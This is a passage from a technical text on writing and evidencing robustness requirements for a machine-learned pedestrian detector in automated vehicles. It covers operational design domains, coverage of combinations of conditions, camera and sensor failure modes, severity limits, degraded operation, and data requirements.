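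An exclusion is a factual claim about the model, and it can be wrong. For example, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that degrade a camera's image. Heat can change the picture the model receives even though it does not change the lane markings. An exclusion therefore needs a reason, and preferably a test result.

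The remaining attributes need ranges, preferably in physical units. Two test drivers may disagree about "heavy fog", whereas an instrument can measure visibility in metres. Units also expose conflicts with RQ1. If the ODD allowed fog with a visibility of 40 metres, no camera could detect a pedestrian at 50. Ego's designers could exclude such fog, or allow it only at lower speeds. At 40 km/h, with the same delay and braking rate as before, the car needs 28 metres to stop. ISO's definition format supports such conditional statements, but RQ1's detection distance would then have to vary with speed.

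The first few entries for Ego might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Attribute | Decision | Range or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Keep | Visibility of at least 100 m |
| Rainfall | Keep | 0 to 10 mm per hour |
| Illumination | Keep | Daylight, including a low sun |
| Pedestrians | Keep | Adults and children, on foot or in wheelchairs |
| Air temperature | Exclude, if camera tests support it | No visible effect on the image from −10 to 40 °C |
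| Connectivity | Exclude | The detector uses no data link |

### How many combinations six features produce

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues chose six features and gave each a few levels:

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
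| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage | none, minor, severe | 3 |

They list damage under "environment", so it is presumably damage to the sign. Damage to the lens would fall under RQ3.

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Under the robustness requirement, MLR2, the detector must reach the minimum score in MLR1 "over the features and ranges of variability" in the table. This could mean one score for all the images pooled, one for each level of each feature, or one for each of the 1,728 combinations. The accompanying text refers to varying "each of the features", which suggests the second reading.

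Varying one feature at a time takes only 16 cases: one with everything normal, three more for each four-level feature, and two more for each three-level feature. (A case here is a combination of levels, and testers need many images for each.) If the detector fails in one of these cases, the cause is obvious. But they never combine rain with fog, or a dark evening with a half-hidden sign. They include only 90 of the 183 pairs of levels from different features in the table.

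Pairwise coverage requires each of the 183 pairs to appear in at least one case. Rain and fog have four levels each, so they form 16 pairs, and a case can contain only one of these. At least 16 cases are therefore needed, and a set of 17 can cover all 183 pairs. Testing all the pairs this way takes about as much effort as changing one feature at a time, but it makes a failure harder to trace to its cause.

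Three-way coverage requires every triple of levels to appear, four-way coverage every set of four, and so on. For t-way coverage, the lower bound is the product of the t largest level counts.

| Coverage | Lower bound on cases | What a complete set can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 16 | Failures that need two abnormal levels together |
| All pairs | 16 | Failures that need three particular levels together |
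| All triples | 64 | Failures that need four |
| All sets of four | 192 | Failures that need five |
| All sets of five | 576 | Failures that need all six |
| All combinations | 1,728 | Failures within a level, or from a feature not in the table |

Suppose the detector fails only when fog is high, the light is dark and something covers half the sign. These conditions occur together in 48 of the 1,728 combinations. Changing one feature at a time will never reveal the failure. A pairwise set may include this triple by luck, but it probably won't, because each case contains 20 triples, so 17 cases contain at most 340 of the 847 possible triples. Pairwise testing assumes that failures rarely need three conditions at once. That assumption is doubtful for images, because fog, darkness and obscuration all reduce the contrast of the same few pixels, and three mild reductions may cause a failure that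 no two of them would.

Engineers can remove impossible combinations first. If glare comes only from the sun, it cannot occur in the dark, and 432 of the 1,728 combinations disappear. Those combinations have to stay if glare can also come from oncoming headlights. Adding one feature with four levels, such as distance, would raise the total from 1,728 to 6,912 but leave the lower bound for pairs at 16. Testers therefore find low orders of coverage attractive, but a claim of pairwise coverage becomes weaker as the table grows. ISO requires manufacturers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage. A requirement that names the order of coverage gives that comparison a definite pass criterion.

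### Partial operational domains

Writing a separate requirement for each of 1,728 combinations would be unmanageable. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues group them into partial operational domains (PODs), bounded subsets of the ODD, and attach requirements to the groups. They represent each POD as a tree that divides into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, with branches ending in particular values, such as "sun" under "weather". Each node also records whether the attribute is fixed or variable, and whether it is included or excluded.

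Engineers start with one simple domain, POD₀, where the accuracy, recall and precision thresholds from the case study apply. They then change an attribute that affects the model, for example by replacing sun with rain, to get POD₁. Merging the two, written POD₀ ⊕ POD₁, produces a tree with both sun and rain under "weather". Engineers keep adding PODs until the union covers the whole ODD, except for attributes they have tagged as irrelevant. If a new POD reveals another attribute that matters, they revise the tree and the requirements.

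The published example changes only one attribute, so it does not show a problem that arises when two attributes change. Suppose that one POD covers four levels of rain (including none) without fog, and another covers four levels of fog (including none) without rain. Together they contain seven combinations, because both include the case with neither rain nor fog. But a merged tree has four branches under "rain" and four under "fog", which implies 16 combinations. The nine extra combinations have both rain and fog, and neither POD contains them.

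When all six features are included, six PODs that each vary one of them contain 16 combinations in total, yet their merged tree has every branch of the full table. A completeness check that compared this tree with the ODD would pass with less than 1% of the combinations covered. The rule that the union must span the ODD is sound, but engineers have to apply it to combinations, not branches. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the detailed specification of PODs to later work, so they may intend a merge that keeps track of combinations.

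### One requirement or two

RQ1 and RQ2 put the performance figures in one requirement and the circumstances in another. AMLAS similarly has separate claims about performance and robustness in the safety argument. The York group now argues against this separation because, as Shahbeigi and colleagues write in the paper on camera degradation, the two aspects are "inherently coupled". They rewrite RQ1 to end with "under all conditions defined in" a named POD, so robustness consists of the list of PODs for which the requirement holds.

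If the same figures apply everywhere and the PODs together make up the ODD, then "meets RQ1 in every POD" and "meets RQ1 in every situation" are the same claim. If either condition fails, the two claims are no longer equivalent.

If the figures vary, the joint form is clearly better. Ego might need to find pedestrians at 50 metres in clear weather and at 28 metres in dense fog, where it drives more slowly. With separate requirements, the engineers would have to add exceptions to RQ1 and then check that RQ2 referred to the right one, whereas a joint requirement gives each POD its own distance. The York group also expects the joint form to make the safety case more modular and evaluation more targeted, since each test result belongs to a named part of the domain.

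If the PODs do not make up the whole ODD, the separate form is safer because RQ2 covers every situation in the ODD, even those nobody has thought of, while the joint form covers only the listed PODs. If the team forgets to list hail, the separate form still requires the detector to work in hail, and the first failure there is a breach. Under the joint form, no requirement applies, so nobody is responsible for the failure until someone notices the gap.

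Another reason to keep the in-domain and failure-tolerance requirements separate is that different teams are responsible for them and different standards apply. Shahbeigi and colleagues define their PODs by the state of the camera, so they treat a scratched lens as a condition like rain. This is tidy, but it blurs the distinction between RQ2 and RQ3.

The best arrangement is probably to write joint requirements for the PODs and add a residual clause such as "In any situation inside the ODD that belongs to no listed POD, the strictest applicable limits apply." This clause doesn't help with choosing test cases, but it preserves the "all" in RQ2.

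### Limits for each region and limits on the average

A limit on a miss rate has to apply to some set of situations. The obvious choices are the whole ODD, which gives an average, or each region separately. To see how much this matters, take a limit of 1% on pedestrians whom the detector misses throughout the approach, and suppose that it performs as follows. (The figures are invented, and much too lax for a real car.)

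| Region | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Rain | 8% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Whole ODD | 100% | | 0.97% |

The detector passes on average, although it misses one pedestrian in five in fog. The average miss rate also depends on where people drive. If the manufacturer sells the same car on a foggy coast, where fog accounts for 10% of encounters and clear weather for 82%, the average rises to 2.5% and the detector fails. If the test set contains equal numbers of images from each region, the measured average is 7.3%, which does not match the miss rate on any real road.

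Pai makes this dependence explicit. A trained model that no longer learns always gives the same answer to the same input, so for any particular image it is simply right or wrong. A failure probability arises only because the inputs vary. If Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and 1(x) equals 1 when the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, then

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x

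Pai therefore holds that engineers must carefully characterise the distribution Pr(x) when they define the ODD. The requirement on the aircraft sign detector is also an average, because aviation safety objectives are upper limits on average probability.

Averages suit questions about total harm. A region that a car meets once in ten million journeys contributes little to the total, so spending half the testing effort there may make no sense. An exposure-weighted limit therefore allows each region a miss rate inversely proportional to its share of encounters. If the three regions above each receive a third of the 1% budget, the limits are 0.37% in clear weather, 4.2% in rain and 16.7% in fog. These limits meet the 1% total, but they allow the car to miss one pedestrian in six in fog.

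RQ2 does not permit this, since it requires the same performance in all situations. A limit for every region matches that wording and also protects a person crossing in fog. However, rare regions then need as much evidence as common ones. It makes sense to specify both an average limit and a limit for every region, for instance an average below 1% and no region above 2%. The example detector would meet the average limit but fail the regional one.

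Errors could also be weighted by severity, as well as by exposure. In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that the same error can differ greatly in severity. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may not matter, while missing one in the vehicle's path could be catastrophic. A region where errors are likely to kill may deserve a stricter limit than 2%, even if the car rarely enters it.

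A limit for each region still applies to an average, because each region contains many situations. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians in fog wear dark coats, and the detector misses 30% of them but only 0.5% of the others. The miss rate in fog is then 1.98%, just within the limit. Splitting the region would expose the problem, but each smaller region would still average over different situations. Engineers have to stop splitting at some point, and they should also record where they stopped and why.

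### Attributes that nobody listed

These methods work only with attributes that somebody has written down. ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence where a vehicle operates. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that their six features are sufficient, and say that how to assure the completeness of an ODD is still being researched. Their features do not include snow on the sign, motion blur or the colour of the background.

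Even the taxonomies of road users have changed. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 gave motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians and people with disabilities as examples of vulnerable road users. The 2023 edition added horse riders. A team that had worked from the draft's examples could have trained and tested its detector without any horses. Two years later, BSI advertised further attributes for vulnerable road users and types of motor vehicle in *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), and more additions seem likely.

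Adding levels or requiring higher-order coverage does not make up for a feature missing from the table, because that feature is missing from all 1,728 combinations. If no test image shows a pedestrian with an umbrella, the test set can cover every triple and still not test performance on pedestrians who carry them.

The limits for each region protect against rare conditions, but only those already in the tree. An average over a random sample of real crossings can also reveal missing attributes, because the sample includes umbrellas, horses and whatever else is on the road, at their natural frequency, whether or not anyone has labelled them. Failures they cause raise the measured average failure rate. The effect is small for rare things, since something present in one encounter in 10,000 can add at most 0.01 percentage points, but engineers can examine the individual failures, look for what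 they have in common, and add the missing attribute to the tree.

### Deriving the domain from data

A method developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) constructs the ODD from recorded data on the operating conditions a system has already encountered. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) present it in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, where they argue that experts can often give the range of each parameter but find it almost impossible to specify in advance how the parameters depend on each other.

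Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor point. The method assigns to any new condition x an affinity αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is 1 at the anchor and falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. It then combines the affinities to all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

A condition belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Two anchors that each give an affinity of 0.6 have a combined value of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so several moderately close anchors can admit a condition that none would admit alone. The method sets the threshold using held-out recorded data, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine ODD conditions. If examples of conditions outside the domain are also available, the method narrows the nearest curves until those points fall outside the ODD.

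Christensen and colleagues tested this method on simplified vertical and horizontal versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the true domain was known. The vertical version had 622,110 anchor points and the horizontal one 385,925. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted lay inside the true domain. But with the threshold set for a 10% exclusion rate, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded data left large parts of both domains uncovered.

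The method was much better than drawing the smallest convex shape around the data, which also encloses any holes. In a separate test with a region cut out of the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 55% of the points in the hole. The new method accepted 4%, or about 0.6% when given examples from the hole to exclude.

The researchers state that their ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that do not. Defining RQ2 by such a domain would also raise the same problem as the AMLAS definition of robustness, because a detector trained without fog might not be required to work in fog.

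Nor does the method find attributes that nobody listed. The collision-avoidance data consist of a few numerical parameters. For a pedestrian detector, someone would first have to decide which conditions to record with each image, and an unrecorded one could not appear in the result. More parameters also make the boundary harder to find. In a sparse synthetic test with only five dimensions, the default settings at a fixed threshold produced a domain that overlapped the true one by less than 3%. (Setting the threshold from held-back data is supposed to help with this.)

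The method is more convincing as a check on an ODD that experts have written. Where the declared domain extends beyond the derived one, the team has committed to conditions for which it has no data. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to supplement expert knowledge, as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case.

### How EASA defines the domain of a learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* separates the domain of the whole system from that of its learned part. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions for which the system is designed. The ODD applies to the "AI/ML constituent", which consists of the model and its pre- and post-processing and is close to what road-vehicle engineers would call the perception component.

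The car and aviation industries use these terms differently. The ODD of an automated driving system in ISO 34503 corresponds to EASA's OD. ISO uses "operational domain" more loosely, for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for testing. An engineer who moves from cars to aircraft may therefore think of the wrong document when reading that a detector must work throughout "the ODD".

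EASA adds the second level because a description of the system's operating conditions lacks the detail developers need to select data and train a model. For the taxiing aircraft, the OD might specify daylight and speeds up to 30 knots. The constituent's ODD would also specify how many pixels high a sign appears, how much motion blurs it, and where the sun is relative to the camera. Developers use the ODD to collect and prepare training data, and later to monitor incoming data during operation. EASA considers a correct and complete ODD definition a prerequisite for adequate data quality.

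Keeping two documents makes it easier to see where the constituent's ODD is narrower than the system's OD. For example, Pai's derivation assumes that the scene contains no other sign or object that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign. This simplifies the analysis, but a pilot cannot ensure that it is true on a real airfield. If the assumption appears in the ODD but not in the OD, a reviewer who compares the two will find the discrepancy.

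How to write these definitions is less settled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) introduces a tabular language for defining both domains and finds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do so. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the constituent's ODD. Six features with a few levels each already give 1,728 combinations, so applicants will have to agree with EASA on what "complete" means for continuous parameters.

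EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in aircraft components below the two most demanding assurance levels, because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives are not yet available. EASA is also preparing formal rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with a second proposal planned for 2026.

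## Choosing and bounding the failures to be tolerated

RQ3 requires the detector to cope with "defined component failures", so it requires nothing specific until someone lists those failures. Each entry needs to state which component can fail, how the failure affects the data that reach the model, the maximum severity to be tolerated, and what the detector must still do. Gauerhof and colleagues leave the list to a failure analysis of the system. They also add a data requirement, RQ13, that the data include enough examples of the effects of each identified failure mode. Any failure the analysis overlooks will therefore be missing from the requirement, the training images and the tests.

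### From a broken part to a changed image

The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list how each part of a system can fail, work out the causes and effects, rank the failures by risk, and act on the worst. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) applies FMEA to a car's front camera. It divides the camera into the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor, and the processor that turns raw readings into a picture, and lists 26 failure modes. For each, it records whether the camera then delivers an altered image or none.

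Seven of the 26 failures, including water in the camera body and a dead processor, can leave the camera without any image. Training cannot solve this if the detector depends on this camera alone. For the other failures, developers can use the recorded effect to decide what kind of pictures to collect.

Some camera failures produce nearly the same image. A broken vibration-reduction unit looks like poor focus, and dust on the image sensor looks like dirt on the lens, so Ceccarelli and Secci merged these pairs in their experiments. A specification should still list them separately. A washer jet can remove dirt from the outside of the lens, but a workshop has to open the camera to remove dust from the sensor.

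Ceccarelli and Secci could not complete the ranking because they found no data to support credible risk ratings. Five years later, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues still found no robust body of research on how these sensors degrade (*Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, 2025, a report for the US road safety regulator NHTSA). Teams therefore have to choose which failures the system must tolerate largely by using expert judgement and considering each failure's effect, and they can't yet show that the failures they leave out are rare.

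Components that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, need further entries. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists four faults inside the lidar: a tilted housing, a displaced housing, lost laser beams and circuit noise. It also lists three from outside: electromagnetic interference, signals from other cars' lidars, and dirt on the surface. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) extend the catalogue to radar and sort all faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. Sorting by origin helps assign the work, since hardware, calibration and software faults fall under ISO 26262 and environmental interference falls under ISO 21448.

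FMEA starts from parts, so it can overlook disturbances in which no part has failed. A parameter diagram, or P-diagram, starts from the output instead. Engineers draw the system as a box with an input and an output, then list the "noise factors", which are influences that disturb the output and that the designers do not control. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* lists 30 such factors for cameras, building on a framework by Chan and others that was previously used for lidar.

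### The 2025 camera framework, step by step

In their position paper on camera degradation, Shahbeigi and colleagues turn noise factors into requirements in three stages. They assume the expert consultations instead of holding them, so the numbers only illustrate the method.

In stage 1, they select the factors that matter to the model. They keep a factor if it changes the brightness, colour or position of pixels, and exclude it if it affects only the frame rate or causes dropped frames. Their table has 22 factors in five groups. Each factor has two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for lens scratches. They also record dependencies, for instance that scratches tend to occur with obstructions.

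In stage 2, they combine the states within each group into a grid.

| Group | Examples | All combinations of states | Published grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | Misaligned lens, impure glass | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, displaced camera | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated sensor, extreme temperature | 12 | 12 |
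| System interaction | Windscreen distortion, unstable power | 24 | 24 |

In stage 3, each row of a grid becomes a POD with a performance requirement. The five grids have 252 rows in total, including one row per grid where everything is normal.

Shahbeigi and colleagues present all five grids as pruned of impossible combinations, but only the usage grid is smaller than the full product. It has 108 rows because it leaves out every case in which something has hit the vehicle but the camera has not moved. The table lists two more dependencies within this group, but the published rows do not apply them. One row, for example, has a light scratch and no obstruction. Keeping that row is sensible, since a clean lens can be scratched. Conditions that often occur together can still occur separately, so a dependency should remove only combinations that cannot happen.

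Another dependency, which separate grids cannot represent, links mount vibration in the group for change over time to camera displacement in the usage group.

Multiplying the five grids gives 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 combinations, which explains why the groups are kept apart. But the 22 factors form 231 pairs, and 191 of these combine factors from different groups. If engineers work through one grid while the other groups stay normal, the two factors in any of these 191 pairs are never abnormal at the same time. For example, a scratched lens belongs to the usage group and a saturated sensor to the environment group, so no row combines scratches with glare from a low sun, which is when they scatter the most light into the image. Manufacturing variation is an even clearer case, because a camera made with slightly impure glass keeps it for life, and every scratch adds to its effect.

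Allowing at most two abnormal states at a time, in any groups, would include these pairs with less effort. The 22 factors have 30 abnormal states between them, which gives one normal situation, 30 with a single degradation and 427 with two. These 458 situations include every cross-group pair but omit the rows of the published grids that combine three or more degradations. That loss seems acceptable, since those rows include a camera that is simultaneously displaced, contaminated, heavily obstructed and heavily scratched.

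### Failures that the image does not show

Shahbeigi and colleagues drop factors that affect only the timing of frames because these leave the content of each image unchanged. But RQ1.1 allows only one miss in five frames. If the camera loses every fifth frame, the detector uses that whole allowance even if it misses nobody in the other four. At 60 km/h and 30 frames a second, Ego travels 56 centimetres between frames. Unless the software corrects for this motion, a one-frame delay therefore shifts a pedestrian's reported position relative to the car by 56 centimetres, which exceeds the 50 centimetres in RQ1.2. A framework about image quality can leave out timing faults, but the list of failures to be tolerated must include them.

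Calibration is the system's record of each sensor's position and orientation. A minor collision, a new windscreen or a suspension repair can make it wrong. Stowe and colleagues report that the vehicle may then give no warning, because the sensor itself still works. The model still detects the pedestrian but puts them in the wrong place. Turning a camera sideways by 0.57 degrees shifts the estimated position of a pedestrian 50 metres away by 50 centimetres, which is the entire allowance. Tilt can cause a larger error in systems that judge distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road. If the camera is mounted 1.3 metres high, a tilt of 0.1 degrees can make a pedestrian at 50 metres appear to be almost 54 metres away.

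The component may also lose a sensor altogether. Ego has a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing two views. If one half fails, the other half shows the pedestrians, so the detector might still find them but not locate them to within 50 centimetres. In a vehicle that combines camera, lidar and radar, the consequences depend on which sensor fails and what the others can measure. The entry should therefore name the lost sensor and the outputs the component must still provide.

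Faults in the computer that runs the model leave the image unchanged but can corrupt the network's learned parameters. These are stored as binary numbers, and radiation or a worn memory cell can flip a single bit. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a parameter with the value 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Limiting a fault to one flipped bit therefore does not limit its severity. It makes more sense to classify these faults by how the hardware handles them. If error-correcting memory repairs the bit, the detector can be required to perform as normal. If the hardware detects an error that it cannot repair, the component should report it. Errors that escape detection are harder to deal with. Testers can look for them by injecting faults into a driving system, and Possenti and colleagues name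 two tools for this, AVFI and DriveFI.

### Setting the severity limit

"Scratched lens" is too vague to be a defined failure, because it covers everything from a hairline scratch to a lens so worn that it looks frosted. In a case study of a driverless regional train in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions.

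The camera framework of Shahbeigi and colleagues defines its scratch levels by the performance they are supposed to test. A "normal" scratch is visually insignificant, a "low" one is tolerable for the model and a "high" one impairs object detection. By definition, then, a detector tolerates low scratches and cannot perform as required with high ones. Of the 108 usage rows, 60 include at least one high state. If the levels of obstruction have the same meaning, no detector can meet the requirements attached to those 60 rows.

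The limit has to be a quantity that someone can measure without running the detector. It could be the loss of contrast when the camera views a test chart for scratches, an angle for misalignment, and the longest gap in milliseconds for lost frames. Published severity levels rarely have this form. Ceccarelli and Secci laid 16 pictures of scratched lenses over street images, and Stowe and colleagues sandblasted acrylic sheets to imitate pitting at three levels. Both methods produce reasonable test material, but a workshop cannot check a customer's car against them.

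The right limit depends on how much the sensors wear in service. The average car on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, while one data sheet that Stowe and colleagues cite lists a life of 10,000 hours or 10 years for some long-range radars. Suppose the detector tolerates a 10% loss of contrast and lenses typically reach it in their seventh year. The manufacturer can retrain the model to tolerate more, or require a new lens in year six. If it does neither, the car will drift out of specification, probably without the owner noticing.

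### Full performance, lower performance or withdrawal

RQ3 allows no reduction in performance, which suits slight wear. For more serious failures, the specification can instead set a lower level of performance that the vehicle can still use safely, or require the component to report the failure and stop supplying its output for driving.

Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, make a similar choice for each fault in a model of a driverless car. After a fault, the car may drive on normally, drive on in a degraded mode, or only carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place. Perception must retain 85% of its original capability for normal driving, 70% for degraded driving and 50% for the manoeuvre. In their baseline, the loss of a camera, lidar or radar leads to degraded driving, as do misalignment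 and contamination, while excessive network delay permits only the manoeuvre. Ferreira and Fallahi invented all these values to demonstrate the method.

For Ego, one requirement of each kind might read as follows (the figures are again illustrative):

- RQ3a, full performance: with lens wear that lowers image contrast by at most 10% on the test chart, the component shall meet RQ1 in every situation inside the ODD.
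- RQ3b, lower performance: with a contrast loss of more than 10% and at most 25%, the component shall report degraded operation and shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing when Ego is 30 metres away, within the limits of RQ1.1 and RQ1.2. In fog, it shall report that it cannot support driving.
- RQ3c, withdrawal: if no new frame arrives for 100 milliseconds, the component shall report loss of perception within a further 50 milliseconds and shall not present older detections as current.

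RQ3b is safe only if the vehicle slows down when it receives the report. Ego needs 28 metres to stop at 40 km/h, so 30 metres is enough at that speed, but not at 60 km/h. The speed limit must be a requirement on whichever part of the vehicle enforces it. The contrast bands also need a final entry for losses above 25%. Without it, a badly worn lens would count as an undefined failure, and the component would not be required to report it.

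Withdrawal is the easiest of the three to justify on paper, because the detector then only has to report its condition accurately. Manufacturers of driver assistance told Stowe and colleagues that they disable a system when a health check reveals degraded performance, since the driver remains responsible for the car. In a car without a driver, the same policy leaves passengers at the roadside. Ferreira and Fallahi's reference design failed their safety check in six cases under the baseline policy. It passed without any hardware improvements once they allowed the car to stop, instead of driving on, after losing its cameras, lidars or radars. They acknowledge that their cost figures leave out interrupted journeys and towing.

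In the worst of the six cases, the car lost its radar in urban fog and could not estimate the relative speed of objects ahead well enough. In the model, radar is the best of the three sensors at this task, and fog weakens the camera and lidar that would have to replace it. The same loss passed the check on a clear day, so one decision per failure may be too coarse. A specification could let the car continue without radar in clear weather and require it to withdraw in fog.

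### Dirt, water and ice on the lens

A scratch on the lens is a failure and rain in the air is an operating condition, but water that rain leaves on the lens could be either, and published lists disagree. Ceccarelli and Secci count rain, dirt and ice on the lens as camera failures. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, describe the European crash-test programme's 2026 protocol, which groups dirt and ice with rain and fog as adverse environmental conditions. Possenti and colleagues call all of these faults, but note that the ISO standards do not count the environmental ones as faults.

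If a wet lens is classed as an operating condition, RQ2 requires full performance whenever it rains inside the ODD, whereas if it is classed as a failure, the specification can set a limit and accept lower performance or withdrawal. A team that struggles to meet RQ2 in rain could therefore avoid the requirement by reclassifying the wet lens as a failure. Consumer testing is more lenient. In its template for manufacturers' field data, Euro NCAP (2025) accepts temporary degradation in some circumstances, provided the manufacturer describes them.

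Stowe and colleagues usefully separate the cases by where the disturbance lies. Scratches, damage and misalignment affect the sensor and its mounting. Water, mud and insects form a film on the sensor's surface, and rain, fog and dust fill the space between the sensor and the object. The sensor's own defects belong under RQ3 and whatever is in the air belongs under RQ2, so only the film needs a further rule.

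That rule could depend on the lens cleaner. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* describes an experiment with a device that blows water off the lens.

 

In that 2026 experiment, a detector found pedestrians in every test on a dry day, in 41.6% of tests in rain with the air jet running, and in 8.3% of tests in rain without it. This was a single small trial, but it shows how much the film of water on the lens depends on the cleaner, which can itself fail. The water that remains while the cleaner works is there whenever it rains, on every car, so it belongs with rain under RQ2. The extra water that builds up when the cleaner fails belongs under RQ3, in an entry for the cleaner. A car without a cleaner has no such entry, so RQ2 must cover the whole film. The same rule applies to ice and a lens heater.

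Whatever rule a team adopts, each disturbance should appear in exactly one place. The camera framework's environment group includes low illumination, which an ODD normally covers already. Crossing that group with the stop-sign features from the previous section would produce cases that combine bright ambient light with low illumination.

### Which conditions each failure must be combined with

If RQ3 applies across the whole ODD, each of the 108 usage states must be paired with all 1,728 combinations of stop-sign features. That makes 186,624 cases, each needing many images. RQ3 does not specify the conditions, so several narrower rules are possible.

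| Failure states | Operating conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 108 usage states | All 1,728 combinations | 186,624 |
| The 48 usage states without a "high" level | All 1,728 combinations | 82,944 |
| The 8 single degradations | All 1,728 combinations | 13,824 |
| The 8 single degradations | A set of 17 that covers all pairs | 136 |

The last row is a good minimum. It combines each degradation with every pair of conditions, so it would reveal a detector that fails only when the lens is scratched, rain is falling and the sun is low. It would miss a failure that occurs only with a third condition or a second degradation. A single event can cause two degradations, as when a stone scratches the lens and knocks the camera out of alignment. Such a pair should count as one entry, because a requirement to tolerate "one failure at a time" would otherwise exclude it.

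How long a failure lasts is a better guide to coverage than the number of cases. Suppose that 2% of driving takes place in fog. If one car in ten is driven for years with a scratched lens, then 0.2% of all driving combines scratches with fog. Suppose also that a camera fails completely once in 10,000 hours and the car stops within a minute. That failure coincides with fog in about 0.000003% of driving, which is about 60,000 times less. Long-lasting wear will occur in every condition in the ODD, so RQ3a has to apply throughout. For a short failure, a team can argue for a smaller set of conditions, as long as the car does stop within the minute.

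The estimate treats failures and weather as independent, but they often are not. Cold weather puts ice on the lens and damp air puts condensation inside it, so these failures occur mostly in conditions that already make detection hard. Combinations with a common cause need to be on the list even if the product of their separate frequencies is negligible.

Engineers may also be able to avoid testing every combination of conditions. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) presents ALONSO, a method that chooses which settings to test and estimates from the results where a detector stops meeting its requirement. It edits street images to add fog, low light, rain or snow, each at nine intensities and up to three at a time. Three kinds of weather together have 729 settings, and ALONSO is designed to locate the boundary without testing them all. The severity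 of a scratch or a misalignment could in principle be added as another scale, which would give the contrast limit in RQ3a for each kind of weather. That would require a realistic simulation of wear, and no validated wear model existed when Gauerhof and colleagues looked for one in 2020.

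## Gathering evidence for performance inside the domain

Evidence that a detector meets RQ2 consists of both data that contain the situations in the ODD and test results on those data. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore derive fourteen data requirements, RQ4 to RQ17, from the safety requirements. They check a public data set against these before evaluating the network they trained on it.

### From robustness requirements to data requirements

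The data must be relevant to Ego's task, complete, accurately labelled, and balanced between classes and features. The robustness requirements enter through completeness, which requires a "sufficient range" of examples of each of the following:

- RQ9: environmental factors within the ODD
- RQ10: pedestrians within the ODD
- RQ11: distances from the crossing, up to the distance at which the car has to decide
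- RQ12: levels of occlusion, where something hides part of a pedestrian
- RQ13: effects of identified system failures

RQ9 to RQ12 support RQ2, and RQ13 supports RQ3. None of them defines "sufficient". *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* adapts these requirements for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system, and deliberately replaces the word. The adapted requirements specify distances from 10 to 100 metres, pedestrian speeds up to 15 km/h, and the complete range of environmental factors. A reviewer can check all of these only because SMIRK's ODD allows so little variation. For Ego, RQ9 could cite the ODD's table of attributes and ranges and state the required order of coverage.

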